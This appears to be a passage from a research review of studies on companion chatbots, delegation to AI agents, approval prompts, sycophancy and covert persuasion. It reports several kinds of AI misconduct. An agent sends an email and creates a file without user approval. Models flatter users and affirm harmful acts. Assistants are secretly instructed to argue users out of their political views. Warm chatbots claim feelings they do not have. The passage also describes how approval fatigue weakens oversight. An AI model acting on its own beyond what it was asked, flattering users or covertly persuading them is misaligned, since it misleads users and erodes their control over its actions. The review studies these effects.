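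Appeal and attachment both peaked at a moderately warm setting and declined towards the warmest. Memory of earlier conversations, which companion apps advertise heavily, made no difference to how much people liked the chatbot and made it seem only three points more like a friend. Perhaps memory had little effect because five-minute conversations on topics picked from a menu gave the chatbot little worth remembering.

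### A fading first impression

After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points. Slightly more than half of this change came from participants getting used to the cold chatbots' drier style, as ratings of those chatbots rose by 0.19 points per session. The rest came from people getting tired of warmth, as ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session.

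Ratings of helpfulness stayed about the same throughout, and users rated warm and cold chatbots equally helpful. So a developer who asks users for a rating after one conversation will overestimate how much those users will value warmth a month later. Training a model on raters' quick preferences leads to the same error.

### Sadness at the end, and a goodbye

Attachment, by contrast, grew. Every Friday participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose by about 1.9 points a week on average. It rose faster with warmer chatbots, by another 0.6 points a week for each full step of λ.

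These changes are small, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. People are often a little sad when a course or temporary job ends, and participants were also about to lose work that paid £12 an hour. The pay and the ending applied to everyone, so they can't explain why the warm chatbots scored higher than the cold ones, but they could explain much of the rise over time. The average answer was also below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant didn't quite agree with feeling sad.

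Self-reports like these take little effort, so the researchers added a test that took more. After all the other tasks, they told participants that the servers would be shut down, and that they could say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44 percent chose to say goodbye, and they had reported far more sadness than the others (66 points against 36). The questionnaire was therefore measuring something that also showed in behaviour.

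Of the people with only one session, 28 percent said goodbye. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to one session or twenty, and they say this comparison can't establish cause. The 16-point difference may have other causes. People who sign up for a month of daily tasks and complete them may be more conscientious, and it's natural to take more trouble over a farewell after four weeks than after 40 minutes, even without feeling attached.

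The warm chatbots did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Kirk and colleagues suspect these people were curious about how it would respond. After saying goodbye, almost 16 percent felt more negative towards the coldest chatbot, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent for the other versions.

### Wanting without liking

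Kirk and colleagues interpret the fading appeal and the growing sadness with an idea from addiction research. "Liking" is the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting" is the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a long-time smoker may crave the next cigarette badly and barely enjoy it. If chatbots had a similar effect, a user might keep returning to conversations she no longer enjoyed much.

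The team looked for this in individuals by fitting a trend line to each person's ratings over the month. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable the person found the chatbot, and wanting by the sadness question. The table shows the percentage of participants with each combination.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 44.8 | 23.4 |
| Wanting fell | 12.7 | 19.1 |

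The paper describes the 23.4 percent of participants whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. This label is too strong, because the group includes anyone with a rise in wanting and a fall in liking, however slight. Wanting rose for 68.2 percent of participants and liking fell for 42.5 percent. If the two changes were independent, 29 percent (0.682 × 0.425) would have been in this group by chance. The actual share is lower, so liking and wanting mostly moved together.

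Sadness that something has ended is also an odd measure of craving. The team asked a better question, whether people wished they could turn to the chatbot with their problems outside the daily sessions, but counted it as a measure of reliance. Because the conversations were scheduled, the trial could not record whether anyone sought more of them.

The random assignment still allows a fair comparison of how often the pattern appeared with each chatbot. Kirk and colleagues report the difference as a number needed to harm, an epidemiological measure of how many people must be exposed to something for one extra person to be harmed. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk. For warm chatbots compared with cold ones, one version of the paper gives 23, or about 4.3 extra people per hundred, and another gives 20, or 5 per hundred. The figure of 20 corresponds to roughly 26 people in a hundred showing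 the pattern with a warm chatbot and 21 with a cold one.

Companion apps combine a warm manner with emotional subjects. Compared with a cold chatbot that debated policy, this combination had a number needed to harm of 11 in one version and 12 in the other, meaning that about 9 or 8 more people per hundred showed the pattern counted as harm. These rates would be more serious for an illness than for this pattern, which is defined by the direction of two trend lines after two or three hours of conversation. Part of the difference also arises because people came to like the cold chatbots more, which kept them from being counted as showing the pattern.

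Other evidence also weakens the comparison with addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that word games were more habit-forming than Replika in a follow-up four weeks after the three-week trial that assigned people to one or the other. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies which concluded that people's bonds with chatbots and robots can matter to them, but that the studies don't show true attachment or a behavioural addiction. Kirk's trial gives good evidence that warmth makes people somewhat sorrier to stop. Finding out whether this grows into something users can't control will take longer studies that let people use the chatbot when they want.

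### No gain in well-being

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contacts and general well-being. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into a score for emotional health and one for social health. The chatbot's warmth made no detectable difference to either. The confidence intervals exclude any harm larger than about 0.1 standard deviations and any benefit larger than about 0.13. This null result is therefore much firmer than that of the smaller Replika trial.

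Warm chatbots put people in a slightly better mood during the conversation than cold ones did, by 2.9 points, but this advantage shrank over the month. Jessie's users and the students who talked to Sam also felt relief at the time but no lasting benefit.

The topic of conversation again had an effect. Unexpectedly, people who discussed their emotions for a month ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. To find out whether emotional talk had harmed people or policy debates had helped them, the team compared both groups with people who had only one session. The emotional group was no worse off than the single-session group, and the policy group was better off, by 0.16 standard deviations in one version of the paper and 0.09 in another.

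Kirk and colleagues infer that emotional conversations are more a missed opportunity than a danger. This inference rests on the same unrandomised comparison as the finding about goodbyes. It would be surprising if debating policy with Llama calmed people, and those who stuck with it for a month may have been in better spirits to begin with than those who signed up for one session. There is stronger evidence, from the randomised comparison, that talking to a chatbot about their problems every day did people no more good than talking to it about something else.

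That result applies to a general sample of adults, most of whom had no pressing need for comfort, and to a text-based model from 2024. A newer model might give better advice or be harder to give up, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one.

### Who became attached

Participants who had used AI heavily before the trial reported 11 points more sadness at parting from the chatbot than those who had rarely or never used it, and scored 20 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in future. The gaps were even larger between people who had said beforehand that they liked the idea of a sociable AI and those who were sceptical. Religious participants and those from ethnic minorities also scored higher on several measures of attachment. Lonelier, more isolated people found the chatbot slightly less engaging than others did, but were more inclined to seek AI companionship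 afterwards.

Participants were assigned their chatbots but not their habits or beliefs, so the differences between these groups don't show that earlier AI use made people vulnerable. Kirk and colleagues also ran 104 more informative tests of whether a warm chatbot with emotional subjects affected some groups more than others. None of the results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Heavy users were more attached to every kind of chatbot, including the cold one.

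Much of people's attachment to a chatbot may come from what they bring to it. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first the users saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of it began to move closer to their views of their companions, although its makers had given it no special character. The study was not randomised, and about a quarter of the participants dropped out, possibly those who never came to like the new chatbot. But its results fit the finding that what users expect of an AI matters at least as much as how warm it is.

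### Beliefs about AI consciousness

By the end of the month, people with a warm chatbot rated AI assistants in general as seeming more conscious than people with a cold one did, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. The difference was 4.9 points when the researchers asked whether AI actually is conscious, feels emotions, is self-aware, or experiences pleasure and pain. Most participants still thought AI has none of these capacities.

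The questions may have suggested the idea to people, as they probably did in the study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. But people with warm and cold chatbots answered the same questions, so the questions can't explain the difference between the two groups. A simpler explanation is that the warm chatbot had claimed feelings and experiences for a month, and some people came to believe a little of it. Among those who had only one session, the chatbot's warmth made no difference a month later.

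Participants extended the belief from one chatbot to AI in general, so a company that gives its companion an invented inner life may also influence what users think about the moral status of other AI systems. The change could also affect how people treat each other. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The social effects of AI interaction* describes another long-running randomised trial, which will examine whether talking to language models for long periods changes how people perceive others, and so how willing they are to help them.

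## Experiments and scenario surveys on letting an assistant act

Experiments on delegation mostly use simulated money and test email accounts. In scenario surveys, people read a description of a task and say how much of it they would hand over to an assistant.

### Six simulated errands

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an assistant that wrote a numbered plan for each errand and then carried it out step by step. The researchers assigned each person to one of four conditions. In the first, the assistant planned and acted alone. In the second, participants could edit the plan. In the third, they could check and correct each action, and in the fourth they could do both. Three of the six errands started with a flawed plan. The table shows how often each errand ended correctly, in percent.

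| Errand | Initial plan | Assistant alone | User edits plan | User checks actions | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Book return flights | Correct | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
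| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

Involvement helped when users could fix a specific error. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, and the assistant performed only one action per step, so it always missed one. People who could edit the plan could split the step, though few got the errand right. On the trip to Japan, the assistant usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The success rate rose to only 23 percent when people could check the assistant's actions and correct the itinerary.

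Involvement also lowered the success rate for the alarm, from 95 to 75 percent, because people edited a plan that was already correct. Overall, the differences between the four conditions were small enough to be due to chance. People who did more of the work found it more demanding and felt less confident.

To measure trust, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome, and later asked the same about its execution. They counted trust in a plan as calibrated if someone trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. This trust was calibrated about 50 percent of the time in all four conditions, the same score someone would get by trusting every plan. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, about 87 percent trusted the flawed ones and 87 percent trusted the flawless ones. He and colleagues think the plans misled people because they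 were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

This way of scoring trust is too harsh in places. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but it led to a correct payment 78 percent of the time without any help, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for Japan almost always failed, even though it counted as flawless. The scores for trust in the execution don't have this problem and lead to the same conclusion. People judged about 65 percent of the outcomes correctly, whether or not they had been involved. Those with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly less accurate.

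### Newer assistants

The assistant in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is long out of date, so its success rates are a poor guide to current products. But people still have trouble checking newer agents. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web agent. In one task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant, who was ordering pizza, read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart contained two.

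The team then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task reasonably. The neat plans in the older experiment probably misled people for the same reason.

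In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct, failed a visible check, or contained a defect that passed every check. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. A booking for the wrong date is more like a silent defect, since the payment goes through and the confirmation arrives as usual.

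Both studies are small, and the researchers chose tasks or planted defects to produce errors, so the results can't show how often current agents fail. They suggest that a better model doesn't make users better at spotting its remaining errors.

### Delegation regret

Users can also be unhappy with an agent that makes no error. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five errands with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used an agent this capable. After each errand they rated it on scales from 1 to 5.

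| Errand | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check files before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students objected to OpenClaw sending the email without showing them a draft, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation.

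The schedule is a clearer example than the email, though a milder one. OpenClaw saved it as a file that nobody had asked for, and 8 of the 20 students were surprised by this even though the schedule was useful. With the email, the agent had been asked to write and send it, so it arguably had permission. One student admitted having told it to send the email but still expected a chance to review it. The email also got the lowest success rating, so some of the unhappiness may have been about quality.

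Pochampally and colleagues conclude that students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, rather than because the stakes were high. Their evidence is that the students were relaxed about the submission check, where a mistake could have hurt their grade. But in that task OpenClaw only identified the file to submit. If it had uploaded the file itself, the students might have objected just as much. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways and everyone did them in the same order.

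The students were evidently happy for the agent to search and suggest, but wanted to approve anything before it was sent. A booking assistant could cause the same regret by reserving a table at a good restaurant when the user only wanted to see the options.

### What people would hand over

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey described 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task).

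Average answers were highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), followed by learning (2.26), household management (2.09) and personal finance (2.07). They were lower for work (1.96), physical health (1.95) and creative work (1.93), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). People disagreed most visibly about personal finance, where they would hand over the entire task in 17 percent of answers and none of it in 19 percent.

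The low score for emotional support can be consistent with the popularity of companion chatbots. The question suits tasks an assistant can do without the user, such as booking a trip, better than emotional support, which the user has to take part in. In their own words, people mostly asked for help with emotional distress rather than for an AI to take it over, and one wanted "a sounding board". Someone who wants that kind of help might well talk to a companion chatbot regularly.

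Trust was the strongest predictor of what people would delegate. After adjusting for the other answers, each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with 0.47 points more delegation. An extra point of expected savings went with only 0.07 points more, and an extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling went with 0.08 points less. Privacy concerns made no detectable difference after the same adjustment.

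However, people answered all these questions in the same sitting. Someone who likes the idea of an AI planning her holiday may report both more trust and more willingness to delegate, without either causing the other. The small effect of savings is an average over tasks as different as translating a text and coping with distress, and it might be larger for flights alone. The median price people would pay for a one-off task was ten dollars, and 29 percent of the answers were zero.

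Many respondents wanted what Wheeler and colleagues call bounded autonomy, in which the AI does most of the work but leaves important decisions to the user. One wanted an assistant to arrange appointments but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But respondents explicitly asked to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 8.8 percent of the written answers. Either most people didn't mind the AI acting without approval, or they assumed it would ask.

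In the survey, respondents chose to hand over the entire task most often for communication (25 percent of answers). Yet nearly all the students who watched OpenClaw send an email wanted it to ask first. These were different people judging different tasks, but it is easier to approve of full delegation before seeing an agent write to someone on your behalf.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) asked twenty professionals how comfortable they were with delegating, then had them spend half an hour on a data analysis with a current AI agent. Their stated comfort was only weakly related to how much they left to the agent. People who trusted the agent more felt more confident and satisfied, but their work was no better. The results are tentative because the sample was small, and a data analysis at work differs from booking a holiday. Still, a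 survey of what people would delegate is best read as evidence of what appeals to them and as a poor predictor of what they will do.

### Trust after an error

*How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an August 2026 study led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest. The researchers interviewed 25 Europeans who had received wrong answers from AI while shopping online. They then had 590 people read about a shopping assistant that gave either a correct or an invented product recommendation. Those who read about the invented recommendation scored 4.48 on a measure of how far the assistant had violated their expectations, and the others scored 2.18.

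People who felt let down checked more, thought the assistant less competent and trusted it less than before. Lower trust was associated with weaker intentions to use the assistant again or buy the product. Once the researchers accounted for this change in trust, the error had no significant further effect on intentions. *AI hallucinations in tourism* reports a similar sequence of effects from an experiment with 1,004 people. Errors in an AI-written itinerary made it seem less accurate, and so less useful and trustworthy, and people were then less inclined to follow it.

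A notice explaining how the shopping system worked did not significantly soften people's reactions to a wrong answer. In the interviews, consumers cared less about apologies than about changes that would prevent further errors. The researchers did not test whether such changes restore trust. They also measured what people said they would do after reading a short scenario, not what they bought.

The more experience a user's trust rests on, the less it should fall after an error. Suppose a user puts the assistant's chance of getting a booking right at *p*, based on the equivalent of *n* past bookings. After one error, Bayes' rule lowers this estimate to *np*/(*n* + 1). If she has seen nine good bookings out of ten, her estimate should fall from 90 percent to 9/11, or 82 percent. A newcomer who also starts at 90 percent, but only because of an advertisement that counts as about one booking's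 evidence, should drop to 45 percent. A sharp loss of trust after a single error is therefore sensible in a new user but an overreaction in someone who has seen a long and mostly good record.

If both users moved only half as far as the rule prescribes, as participants did in an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the experienced one would end up at 86 percent and the newcomer at about 68, and both would still trust the assistant too much. In that experiment, people's estimates of the AI's accuracy were a better predictor of whether they let it answer than their confidence in their own ability. Estimates partly carry over to the next task, so an error in a restaurant booking can make someone slightly warier of the same assistant's advice on refunds.

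By contrast, Wheeler and colleagues cite well-known experiments in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it still outperformed humans. The shopping study can't show which reaction is more typical, because feeling let down doesn't indicate how much someone's estimate of the assistant has changed. Participants in all of these experiments could see the error. A user who never learns that the assistant overlooked a cheaper flight has no reason to trust it less, so trust in a real booking assistant depends on the errors users discover.

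### Approval prompts as a safeguard

Asking users before each consequential action would prevent most regret about delegating and let them catch errors, provided they read the prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve each action. For the second, an AI model allowed some actions and asked about the rest. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

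| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 |
| A model decides when to ask | 10.0 | 54% | 120 |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 |

Standing rules protected people least, mainly because people rarely used them to decide in advance. They set 114 of 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions when the agent asked. Of those in this group who had to decide about the lounge pass, 61 percent approved it, compared with 32 percent in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps setting the rules had already made them feel protected. Assignment wasn't fully random, since Yan put the last recruits only in the group with rules. All three groups felt about equally in control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well people are protected.

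Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Almost everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and that call counted as unrequested but was hardly harmful. A few people may also have wanted the lounge pass.

Programmers, who get far more prompts, do much worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue."

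Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. The testers also had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and people guarding their own money might do better. Even so, the gap between 60 percent and 13.6 percent is large, and much of it probably arose because more than a third of the actions in Yan's simulation went beyond the request, which gave people a reason to keep reading.

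A confirmation prompt can still be worth showing when users pay little attention to it. In the earlier example, a 400-dollar ticket has a 2 percent chance of carrying the wrong date. If users caught 13.6 percent of wrong dates, the rate at which testers caught dangerous commands, a prompt would save an average of 0.02 × 400 × 0.136, or about 1.09 dollars. At the 5 percent catch rate of a long session, it would save 40 cents. Both amounts exceed the value of the user's time for a five-second tap, about 4 cents. Prompts become harmful when a company relies on them in place of better safeguards or treats the user's tap as proof of informed consent.

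A long run of approvals does not necessarily show growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. An assistant that learned from such approvals would stop asking permission for the actions its user had stopped checking.

Users seem to pay more attention when a prompt asks them to judge something substantial. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans its coding agent proposes, against 3 percent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, and participants in the experiment by He and colleagues sometimes approved flawed plans. But one clear summary before payment probably protects a traveller better than a dozen requests to approve individual steps.

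The main alternative is to have another AI model review the agent's actions. Anthropic began making this the default in most of its Claude apps in late October 2026. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, argues that users may have little or no control over such a reviewer. A reviewing model doesn't get tired after 50 prompts, and it may well stop dangerous actions more often than a distracted person does. But it can't easily tell whether a student wanted to reread an email before the agent sent it to her professor.

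## Experiments on advice, flattery and personal judgement

Bad personal advice can be harder to detect than a practical error such as a wrong date on a booking. A user who asks a chatbot whether she owes her sister an apology may never find out that its answer was bad, especially if it said she had done nothing wrong. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts or the situation warrant. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people who ask for advice.

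### Eleven models and a bag of rubbish

The team gave 3,027 requests for advice, which people had also answered, to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and four other developers. A language model then judged whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. People affirmed the user 39 percent of the time and the models about 87 percent, more than twice as often. The "49% more often" in the paper's summary is the difference in percentage points.

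These rates count only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user. The typical model gave only 885 such replies out of 3,027, so roughly a quarter of all its replies explicitly approved of the user.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives a range from 18 percent for Gemini to 79 percent for Qwen. The models also responded to 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and affirmed the act in 47 percent of the replies that took a side.

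In one of the forum posts, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was wrong. The most popular human answer was that the park had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o answered that it wasn't wrong. It wrote, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable," and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

### Quarrels, imagined and real

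Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four dilemmas adapted from the forum, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. One experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

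In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version took their side and the other did not. In an example reproduced by The Decoder, the agreeable version approves of a user's decision not to invite a sister and praises how the user communicated it. The critical version calls leaving out a brother unjustified and asks the user to consider how he sees it.

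The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the affirming reply than after the critical one, in points on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined dilemma, style varied | Imagined dilemma, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated the reply as good | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
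| Trusted the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trusted the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would come back for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

News reports usually quote the largest effects, a 62 percent rise in feeling in the right and a 28 percent fall in willingness to make amends. Both come from an imagined dilemma. In the live chats about real conflicts, the changes were 25 and 10 percent, which is still large for one short conversation. People probably have firmer views about a quarrel they were in than about one they have just read about. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation.

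A warm tone made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues had found that training a model to be warm also makes it more likely to agree with false beliefs, but here the agreement changed people's judgement, not the tone. People trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written than when the same words were attributed to a human, but it swayed them just as much.

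Affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Many described the flattering chatbot as "fair" or "honest", perhaps because of its wording. According to Stanford (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right, but used neutral, academic language. When one user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, the model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

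### The missing neutral answer

Cheng and colleagues compared affirmation with criticism but had no group that received a neutral answer. In the live chats, people rated how far they were in the right at about 5.2 after affirmation and 4.2 after criticism. Without a neutral group, it is unclear how much of this difference came from flattery raising the ratings and how much from criticism persuading people to see the other side. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

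Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoided the problem by having a second model delete any validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a flattering or a neutral chatbot. The flattering one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng's participants answered different questions, so both results can be right. But together they suggest that much of the gap in the *Science* paper came from the critical replies.

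If a user was wrong, a chatbot that leaves her just as stubborn as before has still failed to help her. The researchers chose imagined dilemmas in which it was clear enough whether the user was wrong, but nobody knew this in the live chats. Some of the 800 people in those chats had presumably been treated badly and owed no one an apology, and the agreeable chatbot gave them the better advice.

### How flattery could pay for itself

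Cheng and colleagues propose that sycophancy sustains itself. Flattered users rate the reply more highly, trust the chatbot more and intend to return. Developers train models partly on such ratings, so the next model flatters more. Because flattered users come back, developers also have little commercial reason to stop the flattery.

These experiments and later studies support the user's half of this loop. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots and choose one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 percent, mostly because they felt it understood them. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They enjoyed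 a validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but they wrote longer messages to one that challenged them and felt they had learnt more from it. A popular chatbot with its default settings had about the same effects as the validating one.

Evidence also supports the developers' half of the loop. Lee cites 2023 research by Anthropic indicating that rewarding a model for answers people like can make it more sycophantic. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew. The withdrawal shows that a company can break the loop when flattery becomes embarrassing, but milder flattery, which users take for objectivity, is less likely to embarrass anyone. Companies also have a large market for chatbots that don't flatter, since 45 percent of people in the choice experiment preferred one.

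### Whose verdict should count

In July 2026 *Science* published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment on the experiments by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng accepts that flattery is a predictable result of training on users' preferences but questions the human responses used as a standard. The main objection is that popular online comments and expert answers may not resemble real social life, where people flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Meng adds that a less agreeable chatbot might seem less empathetic and so put people off.

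Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role, and that users expect one system to be adviser, editor and neutral outsider at once. They had chosen strangers with no stake in the quarrel as the comparison because many people see AI as an impartial source. Judgements from paid online workers were similar. The team concedes that it is still unclear whether a chatbot also flatters more than a close friend would.

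Forum verdicts have other weaknesses. Because the researchers selected posts on which readers had condemned the poster, the human approval rate was zero by design. A model answering at random would have approved of 50 percent of the posters, almost exactly the average the team found. Showing a bias towards the user requires other evidence, such as the ordinary advice questions, where the models approved far more often than people did. Readers and models also get only one side of each quarrel, and popular answers aren't always good. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared top-voted Reddit advice with advice from language models and ranked the models' advice higher overall, including for effectiveness.

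*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison by having people discuss a decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. Using the prompts from the *Science* paper, the researchers found that the chatbot affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87 percent of its conversations, compared with 47 percent for the human advisers. A large gap therefore remains when the comparison isn't with Reddit and the model is newer. Part of the gap may reflect length, since the chatbot wrote 525 words per conversation and the humans 65, which left the humans less room for compliments. Hardly any adviser of either kind openly challenged the other person, so the human advisers, who were strangers, seem mostly to have avoided taking a position where the chatbot approved.

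### Three weeks of agreement

People who use a flattering chatbot usually also have friends who will tell them when they are wrong, but they may stop asking those friends. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans to test whether this happens. Most participants discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions, and the rest used no chatbot. The suggested topics were ones where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

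By the end, people with the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral chatbot. The flattering chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think that people began to compare their friends with a chatbot that seemed to understand them effortlessly. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that getting a friend, relative or partner to understand them would take slightly more effort. They also felt less need to discuss the matter further.

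The effects are small, and the difference in satisfaction comes from an exploratory measure. The trial found no change in intellectual humility or in how much people felt understood by others. But participants felt increasingly understood by the flattering chatbot over the three weeks, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions. In the month-long British trial of warmth, by contrast, a warm chatbot became less appealing over time. Perhaps users tire of a friendly manner sooner than of agreement.

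### Eight weeks of covert argument

Daily use could also give a chatbot chances to change someone's mind. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants kept the unmodified assistant, and some of them had a single conversation at the end with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

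| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from chance, though the shift on the full set of questions is just large enough. One reason for the weak effect is that the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to create openings. Another is that a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. Among people who did receive the argument, Velez and colleagues estimate a shift of 0.068 standard deviations, still far below 0.36.

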